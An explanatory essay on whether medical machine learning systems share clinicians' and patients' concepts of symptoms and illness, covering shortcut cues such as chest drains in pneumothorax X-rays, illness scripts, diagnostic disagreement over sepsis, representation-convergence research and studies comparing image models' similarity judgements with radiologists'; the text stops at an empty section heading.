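# Whether machine learning systems share human concepts of medical symptoms and illness

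## What it means to share a concept of a symptom or an illness

Medical AI systems sort patients and their complaints into categories. One system marks a chest X-ray as showing a collapsed lung, another flags a hospital patient as likely to develop sepsis, and a third reads a description of chest pain and advises calling an ambulance. The names of these categories come from medicine and ordinary speech, but a machine learning system learns to apply them by fitting statistical patterns to examples, and those patterns may not match how doctors and patients think. Researchers use the term *concept alignment* for agreement between the concepts that an AI system and people use to understand a situation. A concept, in this sense, is whatever lets a person or a system pick out cases of a kind, relate them to other kinds and draw inferences from them. Concept alignment matters for safety because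 a system can score well in testing and then fail on exactly those patients for whom its pattern differs from the clinician's concept.

### One X-ray, two routes to the same label

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. In a hypothetical case, a man's X-ray shows both a drain and some remaining air. A radiologist sees the thin edge of the lung with only darkness beyond it and reports a pneumothorax. An image classifier gives the same label, but its score depends almost entirely on the drain.

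*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined a large public collection of chest X-rays and found drains in the majority of its pneumothorax images. Drains treat the condition and play no part in causing it. A cue like this is called a *shortcut* because it predicts the label in the training data without being part of the disease. This shortcut is dangerous because a classifier that relies on drains will tend to miss untreated patients, who are at much higher risk than those with drains. Researchers still use the problem as a test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images and 25% of the other images contained a drain.

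The radiologist and the classifier share a concept in one sense, *same cases*, because they give the same label to this patient and perhaps to every patient in a test set. They do not have the *same neighbours*, because they differ on which cases are similar. For the radiologist, the man's X-ray resembles that of an untreated patient with air in the same place, while for the classifier it is closer to the X-ray of someone who has a drain for fluid and no pneumothorax. They also do not draw the *same inferences*. If someone pulled the tube out, the radiologist would conclude that the diagnosis still stands, but the classifier's score would drop.

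A model and a physician can agree on which patients are similar but disagree on which ones have a condition. Suppose both rank a thousand patients by blood pressure in the same order and judge the same pairs alike, but the model's cut-off for hypertension is 130 and the physician's is 140. They will classify patients with readings between the two cut-offs differently. Their inferences can differ too. An image model might group rashes by appearance as a dermatologist does but have no information about which of them are contagious.

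A person or system can also make the right inferences about an illness but share little else of the concept. A large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, may write correctly that a pneumothorax causes sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and that flying with one is dangerous, yet fail to find one on an X-ray. Similarly, a student who has only studied the textbook may draw sound conclusions but be unable to recognize cases, and may group conditions by the order of the chapters. A difference between model and human in any of these senses is a *concept mismatch*.

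### How clinicians organise diseases

Comparing machine concepts of illness with human ones requires a description of the human concepts, which psychologists of medicine have spent decades trying to provide. One of their main ideas is the *illness script*, which is what someone knows about how a disease typically goes. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, divide a script into enabling conditions (who gets the disease, and in what circumstances), the fault (what goes wrong in the body) and the consequences. The consequences include symptoms, which the patient reports, and signs, which an examiner observes. A finding is what a test or image shows.

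In their example, a young woman enters a doctor's office clutching the left side of her head and says that the headache started slowly. These cues activate the doctor's migraine script, mostly outside his awareness, and he expects the pain to be severe and pulsating and light to bother her. He asks about these symptoms, and if her answers fit, he assumes the rest without checking, for instance that sleep relieves the pain. If she has a fever, a brain abscess script also becomes active, and he has to look for information that distinguishes the two. Because a script shapes what a doctor expects, asks and finds surprising, as well as what he calls the illness, a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that a model shares the script.

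According to Custers (2015) in *Thirty years of illness scripts*, the idea of an illness script entered medicine through early attempts to build AI systems for diagnosis.

*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* discusses scripts alongside two rival proposals, that doctors store a disease as a prototype (an average or ideal case) or as a collection of remembered patients. There is decent experimental support for remembered patients. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) showed skin disorders to medical residents and general practitioners and later tested them on new cases. Having seen a similar case helped more than having seen a dissimilar case of the same disease, so the doctors were not just benefiting from having the disease fresh in mind. The effect lasted two weeks and held whether the doctors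 gave a quick first impression or argued through the alternatives. Norman and Brooks attribute about 30% of diagnosis in their dermatology studies to this kind of specific resemblance, so scripts and prototypes could still account for much of the rest.

When the same researchers attached a standard positive history to the bag holding an X-ray film, radiologists saw about 50% more features, on normal and abnormal films alike. What clinicians find in an image depends partly on what they already suspect. Anyone who uses radiologists' findings as the human standard for a model therefore has to report what the radiologists knew when they looked.

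Scripts also vary from doctor to doctor, because each doctor builds them from different patients. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998), in *The role of illness scripts in the development of medical diagnostic expertise*, found that doctors who had seen more patients with a disease named more of its enabling conditions, and that doctors with more expertise included less basic biomedical detail in their descriptions. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* adds that the training setting and the local pattern of disease shape which scripts a clinician has. *Expert assessment of ChatGPT's ability to generate illness scripts* states that no standardised script exists for any disease. Radiologists can likewise differ over which images look alike, so "the clinician's concept" is shorthand for the concepts of particular clinicians.

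### Disease, illness and the patient's account

Patients have their own concepts of illness. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman and two colleagues drew the standard distinction between *disease* and *illness* in *Culture, Illness, and Care*. Disease is the disorder as medicine defines it, and illness is the condition as the patient experiences and understands it. Kleinman calls a person's working account of an illness an *explanatory model*. His *Patients and Healers* lists eight questions for drawing it out, including what the patient calls the problem, why it started when it did, how it works, how long it will last, and what the patient fears most about it.

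In several of the case histories in *Culture, Illness, and Care*, doctor and patient use the same word but draw different inferences from it. A 60-year-old woman recovering from fluid build-up caused by heart failure kept making herself vomit and urinating in her bed, which the ward staff thought bizarre. Her doctors had told her that she had "water in the lungs". She was the wife and daughter of plumbers, and she pictured two pipes connecting her chest to her mouth and urethra, so she was trying to drain the water. She stopped after someone drew her a diagram. In another case, a cardiologist gave a retired railroad conductor a full explanation of his heart disease, but two years later the man returned with a heart attack. He had ignored nearly all of his treatment, which made sense given his family's and his own belief that angina and coronary thrombosis excluded each other, so that having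 mild angina protected him from a dangerous thrombosis.

The conductor and his cardiologist would have agreed that he had angina but disagreed on almost everything that followed from it. A handful of case histories are too few to show how often this happens, but a chatbot that answers patients runs the same risk, because a reply can be accurate in the doctor's sense of a word and misleading in the patient's. Doctors and patients can also misunderstand each other about whether anything is wrong. *Vagueness in Medicine* points out that a physician who reports finding no disease means that no known disease fits. A patient who feels ill may hear a denial that the illness is real.

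### Whether disease is a biological fact

If nature itself settled what counts as a disease, a model could in principle get the category right without copying anybody's judgement. The philosopher Christopher Boorse holds something close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* sets out his view: the parts of the body have functions, which are their typical contributions to survival and reproduction in the species, and disease is functioning that falls more than a certain distance below the average for the relevant group. (Boorse reserves "illness" for a disease that people also judge undesirable, or that earns the sufferer special treatment or an excuse, which is not Kleinman's usage.)

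Critics of defining disease statistically point to tooth decay, which is so widespread that it looks normal but is still a pathology. They also ask who chooses the comparison group and how far below average counts as disease. Constructivists argue that people first find a condition harmful or objectionable and then look for a bodily process to blame. Their best evidence is historical. A nineteenth-century American physician diagnosed enslaved people who tried to escape with a disease he named "drapetomania", and psychiatry treated homosexuality as a disorder until activists forced a change. Naturalists like Boorse answer that these diagnoses misapplied a sound concept, since there was no malfunction. They also ask what, other than malfunction, distinguishes medical disadvantages from ones like poverty or a lack of humour, a question constructivists find hard to answer.

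Many philosophers accept a hybrid view, in which a disease requires both a malfunction and a judgement that it does harm. The dispute matters less than it might seem for comparing models with people, because even Boorse concedes that convention sets the cut-off between normal and abnormal. A model cannot learn where disease begins from data alone, so the labels reflect somebody's decision whichever side is right.

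Health workers do not all agree on what counts as a disease. Hofmann (2017), in *Do health professionals have a prototype concept of disease?*, asked 223 of them in Norway, 90% of whom responded, to rate conditions from 0 to 10 by how typical they were as diseases. Lung cancer averaged 9.91 with hardly any spread. Obesity averaged 4.54 with a standard deviation of 3.58, so answers covered most of the scale. Hofmann concludes that health professionals have no prototype concept of disease. That seems too strong, since a concept organised around typical cases would produce roughly this pattern, with firm agreement on cancers and heart attacks and disagreement about less typical conditions. The data also contain at least one error, because the reported spread for Asperger's syndrome is larger than a ten-point scale allows. Still, the broad pattern fits other work, including Tikkinen, Rutanen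 and colleagues (2019), who found that psychiatrists are more willing than other physicians to count mental states as diseases, and that other physicians are more willing than the remaining groups surveyed.

### When experts disagree about the patient

People may differ over whether obesity is a disease and still agree on who is obese. Sepsis, the dysregulated inflammation that can accompany a severe infection, is a harder case. It kills many patients, and there is no definitive test for it. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) gave five vignettes (short written patient cases) to 94 physicians, most of them intensive-care specialists. Each vignette described the whole hospital stay, so the physicians knew how the case turned out. They classified each case as septic shock, severe sepsis, sepsis, a milder inflammatory syndrome or none of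 these.

Rhee and colleagues measured agreement among 94 physicians using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.29, and it fell to 0.11 without the control vignette, an unmistakable case of septic shock that 90 of the 94 identified correctly. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% chose septic shock and 30% chose "none of the above". Physicians who felt strongly confident about the definitions agreed with one another no more than the rest did.

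The physicians classified cases differently even though they knew that severe sepsis means an infection that causes organ damage. Their written explanations contained only one misreading of that definition. They disagreed about whether a given patient had an infection, or whether the infection had caused the damage. The survey is limited because about 17% of the physicians contacted completed it, nearly all of them worked in academic hospitals, and the official definition of sepsis has since changed. The newer definition still leaves both judgements to the clinician, so the disagreement probably persists.

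In the pneumonia vignette, no answer would match more than 34% of these physicians, so 34% is the highest agreement any model could reach. Two of the physicians picked at random would match each other only about a quarter of the time. This limit also varies by diagnosis. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, the kappa for repeated assessments of the same patients was 0.28 for major depression, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. It was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, according to the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller in the collection *DSM-5*.

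"Matching human understanding" is therefore meaningful only for a named group of people and a named task. For diagnosis, a reasonable target is that the model agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with one another, which requires near-perfect agreement on the control vignette and much less on the others. A stricter target is that the model reproduces the clinicians' disagreement, reporting real doubt where they are divided. With patients, matching may mean recognising what the person thinks a word implies and responding to that, even where the medical concept differs. Meeting these targets doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a whole profession can share a mistake.

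### How models acquire their categories

Clinicians build their concepts from patients they examine, treat and sometimes see again, whereas models are trained on records made by other people. A model represents each word, image or patient as an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that inputs with similar consequences for its task tend to get similar embeddings.

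A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text and adjusting its internal settings to reduce its errors. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. The model learns about migraine from how people write about it in textbooks, case reports and patient forums, so what it learns mixes descriptions of the disease with descriptions of the illness.

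Some image models train on images paired with labels. In some datasets, specialists have marked each image. For example, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* uses a dataset in which an image counts as positive if it comes with an outline of a pneumothorax. In other datasets, software extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. Either way, training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, including the presence of a chest drain, which is used to treat pneumothorax. Other image models learn from whole reports. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own report and away from those of other reports, so the model's categories depend on what radiologists choose to write down. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text.

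A model trained on health records uses laboratory results, prescriptions, vital signs and billing codes to predict a later event, such as a diagnosis code, a transfer to intensive care or a death. The event is often a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the illness. The sepsis survey shows that if physicians code the same patient differently, the model learns their coding habits along with the disease.

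Researchers can study a model's categories in several ways. Distances between embeddings show which cases the model represents as similar. A *probe*, a simple classifier fitted on the embeddings, tests whether they contain a particular piece of information. A probe might show that the embeddings of chest X-rays record the presence of a drain, but not whether the model's diagnosis depends on it. Researchers can test that by changing the input. An *invariance test* alters the wording or presentation, keeps the clinical facts and checks that the answer stays the same. If the drain is erased from the image but the trapped air remains, the model should still label it pneumothorax. A *sensitivity test* changes a clinical fact and checks that the answer changes as it should. If the drain remains but the lung is shown fully re-expanded, the model should no longer label the image pneumothorax. Both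 tests are needed because a model that called every X-ray a pneumothorax would always pass the invariance test, and one whose label changed with any edit would pass the sensitivity test.

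## Theoretical reasons to expect shared or different concepts

Invariance and sensitivity tests check a particular model on one clinical fact at a time. Nobody can test every fact, so a hospital that adopts a model has to predict how it will handle the rest. There are theoretical arguments that capable models tend towards one common way of organising the world, and others that ordinary training leaves it largely undetermined which concepts a model learns. How much this matters depends on whether safety requires shared concepts, which has to be argued separately.

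### Concepts before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that an AI system and people must share concepts before the system can be built to act on human values (*value alignment*), because people understand and apply their values through concepts. In one of their examples, a young child and an adult are sharing out juice. The child believes that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each, so both may want a fair split and still disagree about what one looks like. Similarly, a system can follow the rule "treat the sickest patient first" and still misapply it to every patient whose sickness it fails to recognise.

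An earlier paper by some of the same researchers turns this into mathematics for one way of learning values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, use *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches someone act and works out which goals would make those actions sensible. In its standard form, the system computes

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

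where R is a candidate set of rewards (how much the person values each outcome) and the path is what the person did. The term P(path | R) is the probability that someone with those rewards, planning well, would take that path. To calculate it, the system has to assume something about what the person thinks each action leads to, and the standard method assumes that she sees the situation as it really is. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. They add the person's *construal*, C, the simplified picture in which she actually plans, and infer both together:

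P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. The standard method leads to the conclusion that she likes fast food better. The joint method also allows for the possibility that she didn't know the building was unlocked.

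The paper gives an upper limit on how much worse a system can do if it ignores construals:

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards relative to immediate ones, R_max is the largest reward, and D is the largest mismatch between an action's actual results and the results the person expects. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² rises from 2 when γ is 0.5 to 90 when γ is 0.9. Wrong assumptions about concepts can therefore cause the largest losses when consequences unfold over a long time, as they do in chronic illness. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the usual loss could be much smaller.

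Rane and colleagues tested whether this loss occurs in practice by simulating walkers in small grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walkers knew that they could pass through light-blue "notches" in the obstacles, and others treated the whole obstacle as solid. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so reached pink in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people, of whom 70% inferred the right preference in the hard case and 98% or 99% did in the other three cases. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's.

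Each of these correlations rests on only four cases, so they are less impressive than they look. The instructions also told participants that a walker might overlook the notches, and that every walker would choose the preferred goal if it seemed reachable. The experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's concepts when given strong hints, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

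### An illustration with two kinds of chest pain

In the mazes, the person under observation has the cruder concepts, but in medicine the system may be the one that lacks a distinction. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

A triage nurse decides who gets the next free bed. She distinguishes cardiac pain, caused by a heart short of blood, from muscular chest pain, caused by a strained muscle. She takes patients with cardiac pain first, then those with a broken wrist, then those with muscular chest pain. On 100 occasions, one patient with chest pain and one with a broken wrist are waiting together. The chest pain is cardiac on 20 of these occasions and muscular on 80, so she gives the bed to the chest pain patient 20 times and to the wrist patient 80 times.

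Suppose a nurse chooses 100 times between a patient with chest pain and one with a broken wrist. She picks the chest pain patient in all 20 cases where the cause is cardiac and in none of the 80 where it is a strained muscle. A system that learns from her choices but has a single category, "chest pain", would record odds of 20 to 80. Under a common model of choice, the odds of picking one option over another equal *e* raised to the difference in their values, so the system would place chest pain about 1.4 units (the natural logarithm of 4) below a broken wrist. It would model her as favoring wrists but choosing inconsistently, and would rank a man with a heart attack behind a patient with a broken wrist. More records from the same hospital would only make the estimate more precise. At a heart hospital where 80 of the 100 chest pains were cardiac, the same nurse with the same values would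 produce the opposite ranking, and the system would put people with strained muscles ahead of those with broken bones. A system with separate categories for cardiac and muscular chest pain would recover her real priorities from either hospital's records.

The joint method wouldn't give the cruder system the distinction it lacks, because the method only searches through simplified versions of the system's own full representation of the world, which doesn't contain that distinction. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which features mattered in their mazes, and that real settings have countless more.

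"Prerequisite" seems too strong a word for the order of learning, because the joint method learns concepts and values at the same time. A triage system that also had heart tracings might even discover the distinction because the nurse's choices would look so erratic without it. But this objection doesn't address the claim that a system will get values wrong for as long as its concepts are wrong. Evidence against that claim would be a system that demonstrably lacked a distinction clinicians rely on but still matched their priorities at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

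### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are both partial records of the same world, so a model that gets good enough at either should recover the reality behind them.

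"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models could come to organise information in similar ways. A model trained on many tasks has fewer workable ways to organise information than one trained on a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best organisation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which should stop a large model from settling on a needlessly complicated alternative.

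Part of the argument is mathematical. Many models learn by giving similar embeddings to things that occur together. In an idealised version of this training, the similarity between two items equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every photograph and every sentence corresponded one-to-one with an event in the world, these frequencies would be the same in images and text, and models trained on either would learn the same similarities. Colour fits the theory fairly well, since language models arrange colours much as human perception does, and the co-occurrence of colours in images gives roughly the same arrangement.

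Medical data don fit the one-to-one assumption. Two patients with identical X-rays can feel very different, and a patient's description of breathlessness doesn't determine where the edge of the lung is. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models cannot fully converge if their inputs carry different information. They found that more detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together, which suggests that an image model trained on terse radiology reports would converge less with language models than one trained on full reports.

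Their main evidence is a comparison of nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more about which images were similar. To compare language models with vision models, they took captioned images from Wikipedia and checked whether the nearest neighbours of a caption matched those of its image. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16 out of 1, which means that a caption and its image shared one or two of their ten nearest neighbours.

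Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that chance would give about 0.01 on such a test, with ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so the overlap is small but real. They mainly argue that other similarity scores rise with model size because longer embeddings look more alike by accident, and because deeper models offer more layers to compare, which makes a lucky best match more likely. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Models became more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

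If this carries over to medicine, it better supports using a model to retrieve past patients who resemble the current one, which requires the right neighbours, than using it to warn that a patient is unlike anyone in its training data. Such a warning depends on distances, for which the evidence of convergence is poor. It is also unclear why neighbours converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the neighbour and distance measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between their results hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

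Language models could agree with one another and still organise concepts differently from people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds of agreement using a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and supplies the word. Among 67 openly available language models, those that got more than 70% right arranged concepts similarly, while the arrangements in those below 50% varied widely. The researchers then used the arrangement inside one strong model, LLaMA3-70B, to predict human judgements. It correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar two words are, compared with 0.46 for an older kind of word embedding, and sorted objects into human categories with 91% accuracy. When people had picked the odd one out of three objects, it predicted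 their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68% set by disagreement among people.

This is good evidence that text alone can teach a model much of how people organise everyday objects, but it doesn't show the same for symptoms. The model did worst where people had judged by colour or texture, which dermatologists rely on heavily. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also concede that a language model doesn't necessarily use this structure when it writes ordinary text, so a chatbot could represent illnesses sensibly and still give replies that don't reflect this.

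The hypothesis would be doubtful if, after Gröger's correction, more capable models agreed less about which patients are alike. Agreement among models would not help medicine if they disagreed with clinicians, so convergence on medical images needs a direct test against clinicians' judgements.

### Many concepts fit the same labels

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three meanings. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues use this argument to warn that a system can use a word correctly without having the concept people associate with it. They cite an image classifier that had learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

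Many different rules can fit the same training labels. Suppose a training set contains no examples of ten kinds of patient, such as people with a chest drain and a fully healed lung. A rule can either apply the label to each kind or withhold it, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different rules agree on every training case, and any two of them disagree about at least one of these kinds. This counts only differences in which patients receive the label. Huh and colleagues grant that models giving the same answers on the training data can also have distinct internal representations.

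Those who expect shared concepts reply that a preference for simple solutions reduces the number of concepts a system could learn, and that each new task reduces it further. Children learn what "rabbit" means, even though other meanings would fit the examples they hear. But the simplest rule need not be the medical one. On a chest X-ray, the drain used to treat a collapsed lung may well be easier to detect than the lung's faint edge. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems trained for many tasks, and allow that special-purpose systems may settle on shortcuts. That exception would cover a classifier built to detect one disease on one type of scan.

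Training can push a model's concept of a disease away from the human one because it rewards any cue that predicts the diagnosis, whether the cue causes the disease, results from it or merely accompanies it. Researchers have documented such shortcuts in many image classifiers. The usual remedy is to train on more varied data, so that a cue that works at one hospital fails at another. This should help with local quirks, such as the markings a particular scanner leaves on its images. It should help much less with chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs, and a model can therefore still use the drain to predict the diagnosis.

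*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the Platonic hypothesis because similar internal structure across models doesn't settle what that structure represents. The hypothesis therefore risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. For example, ten classifiers would agree with one another if they had all learned to detect chest drains rather than the condition the drains treat.

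Researchers could test both arguments by training many networks on the same labels from different random starting points, with drains left in as a predictive cue, and then testing them on patients in whom the cues do not occur together. If the networks mostly agreed with one another and with radiologists about untreated patients, labels would constrain concepts more than one would expect from the counting, and the source of a cue would affect training more than it appears to.

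### What a body might add

According to theories of *grounded cognition*, bodily and emotional experience is part of a concept, so a system without that experience would lack part of the concept. For example, a language model has read about breathlessness but, unlike a doctor, has never been out of breath. Symptoms are an obvious place to look for such a gap, since they are what patients feel and report.

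The most direct test is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), which asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had also used. Some scales measured general qualities such as pleasantness, while others measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense or by moving a given part of the body. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no credible shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, but in only 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

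The senses included *interoception*, the perception of sensations inside the body, on which the models differed widely. The shortfall was 1.84 standard deviations for GPT-3.5, 3.46 for PaLM and 4.06 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4. Training on images can't alone explain GPT-4's success, because Gemini was also trained on both images and text. All four models are now old. The test is also coarse, because a model could score well by linking the same words to inner sensation as people do, without distinguishing the tightness of asthma from that of angina.

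In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, what properties or situations came to mind for abstract words like "justice". The models gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer emotions and internal states. No model's pattern across words correlated with the human pattern above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better. When the models were asked to rate words directly for qualities such as emotion or touch, the best reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better on this task.

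The 0.97 somewhat overstates how closely people agree, because it compares group averages, and one person's list would presumably score well below it. Averaging can't fully explain the gap between models and people, though, because the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. For abstract words, at least, models seem to have converged on a pattern different from the human one. If the same is true of symptom words, a chatbot might correctly say that breathlessness is frightening when a patient asks, yet not mention fear unprompted when it explains breathlessness.

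Defenders of text-only learning point to people who have been blind from birth. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which blind people handle colour concepts much as sighted people do, although Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite others that find marked differences in what they know about colour. Cardiologists are a closer comparison, since most have never had a heart attack but still diagnose heart attacks well from patients' accounts and test results. The argument from the body is therefore probably weaker for recognising a disease than for understanding a patient's account of an illness. Even there, it would be much weaker if a model trained only on text agreed with patients about which pains feel alike as closely as patients agree with one another, including for pairs of pains that its training text never compares.

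## Comparing models' similarity judgements with clinicians'

The most direct way to find out whether a concept has the same neighbours for a model as for a clinician is to collect similarity judgements from both and compare them. One of the two main methods correlates whole tables of similarities, and the other repeatedly poses a simple choice.

### Tables, triplets and neighbours

In *representational similarity analysis*, a clinician rates the similarity of each pair in a set of items, such as diseases or scans. The model's similarities come from either its own ratings or the distances between its embeddings. The researcher then correlates the two lists. A rank correlation uses only the order of the pairs, so the clinician and the model don't need a common scale.

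Suppose a cardiologist and a model each rank the six possible pairs of four conditions from most alike (1) to least alike (6). The ranks are invented.

| Pair | Cardiologist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Angina, heart attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strained chest muscle, strained calf | 2 | 4 |
| Angina, strained chest muscle | 3 | 2 |
| Heart attack, strained chest muscle | 4 | 3 |
| Angina, strained calf | 5 | 5 |
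| Heart attack, strained calf | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, it equals

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 6 and n is 6, so the correlation is 0.83. A correlation this high can still hide mismatches that matter in an emergency department. Here, the cardiologist rates the strained chest muscle as most similar to the strained calf, which has the same cause, while the model rates it as most similar to angina, which hurts in the same place.

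Outsiders often can't see the embeddings of commercial chat models, but they can ask the models for similarity ratings. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of all 2,211 pairs of 67 everyday objects with those of eight people. GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated at 0.78 with the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.77. Agreement was closer within a category (cow and goat) than across categories (cow and phone), with correlations of 0.86 and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini. If the same pattern holds for diseases, models' ratings would match clinicians' more closely for pairs of heart conditions than for pairs of conditions from different specialties. Confusing conditions from different specialties can be dangerous, as with heartburn and a heart attack, which affect different organs but can feel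 the same.

Ogg and colleagues also ran each model repeatedly under different invented names, but no model reproduced how much individual people differ. Such a model could match the average doctor and still fail to show where doctors disagree.

In a *triplet test*, a clinician sees a reference case and two candidates and picks the candidate more like the reference. An image model's choice is the candidate whose embedding is closer to the reference's. Researchers usually measure closeness by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Guessing matches the clinician half the time. In the example above, the triplet "is a strained chest muscle more like angina or a strained calf?" would show the disagreement that the correlation did not. Each triplet gives only one right or wrong answer, though, so a test needs many of them.

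Researchers can also compare two models with each other, without clinicians, by measuring their *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. They list each image's ten nearest neighbours in each model, find the fraction that appear on both lists, and average it over all images. With 2,500 images, the expected overlap by chance is 0.004.

### Eighteen image models and two radiologists

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, used both triplets and neighbour overlap on medical images. A *foundation model* is a network that developers train once on a large collection of data and then reuse for many tasks. The study covered 18 public foundation models, some trained on chest X-rays and others on tissue slides, retinal photographs or ordinary pictures.

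Two of the paper's authors, both board-certified radiologists, judged triplets of chest X-rays. They were told to go by the findings and the clinical picture and to ignore incidental image features. They worked alone and saw no labels or model output. One judged 300 triplets, and the other judged 100 of those. They agreed on 73 of the 100 triplets they both judged, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.459.

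The 18 models agreed with the first radiologist on 42.7% to 51.3% of the 300 triplets, and none did significantly better than chance. Models built for chest X-rays had no clear advantage. RAD-DINO scored 49.7% and TorchXRayVision, the best of the 18, scored 51.3%. Two models, MedGemma and CONCH, scored significantly below chance, but this could be luck because so many models were tested.

How much this shows depends on how good a model had to be to pass. On n triplets, a score has to exceed roughly

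0.5 + 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

to beat chance at the usual 5% level. That is 55.7% for 300 triplets, so a model needed 168 matches. A model whose true rate of agreement was 55% would get there only about two times in five, so the test could easily have missed a weak resemblance to the radiologist. It could hardly have missed a strong one. A model that agreed with the first radiologist as often as the second did would have passed almost every time, and even TorchXRayVision's 95% confidence interval stopped at 57.0%. These models' raw distances are therefore well short of a colleague's judgement, but they may not be entirely unrelated to it.

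One objection is that many of the questions had no good answer. The researchers drew the triplets at random, and in 223 of them either both candidates or neither shared a labelled finding with the reference. The models did no better on the other 77, scoring between 39.0% and 55.8%. The test is much weaker on this subset, because a model needed 48 matches (62%) to pass, so one with a true rate of 60% would usually have failed. RETFound, a model for retinal photographs, scored highest, which suggests that the differences between models are mostly noise in a sample this small. Ambiguity can't fully explain the models' results, however, because the two radiologists agreed on 73% of a sample of the same random triplets. A panel from several hospitals might agree less, since both radiologists work in one field and the second judged only 100 triplets.

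The researchers also relied on the datasets' labels to select those 77 triplets, so they checked the labels too. The first radiologist judged whether one named finding was present in each of 480 X-rays. The dataset label matched his answer on 74.4% of them, ranging from 63.4% in one public collection to 86.3% in another. For the second radiologist, the label matched on 66.0% of a separate set of 150. On 150 X-rays that both radiologists read, they agreed with each other on 74.0%, with a kappa of 0.462, so the first radiologist agreed with his colleague about as often as with the labels. These X-rays were a deliberately even mix of positive and negative cases across 20 findings, some rare, so agreement in ordinary practice may well be higher. But some of the triplets that looked clear-cut from the labels probably weren't clear-cut to a radiologist.

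### What the models agree on

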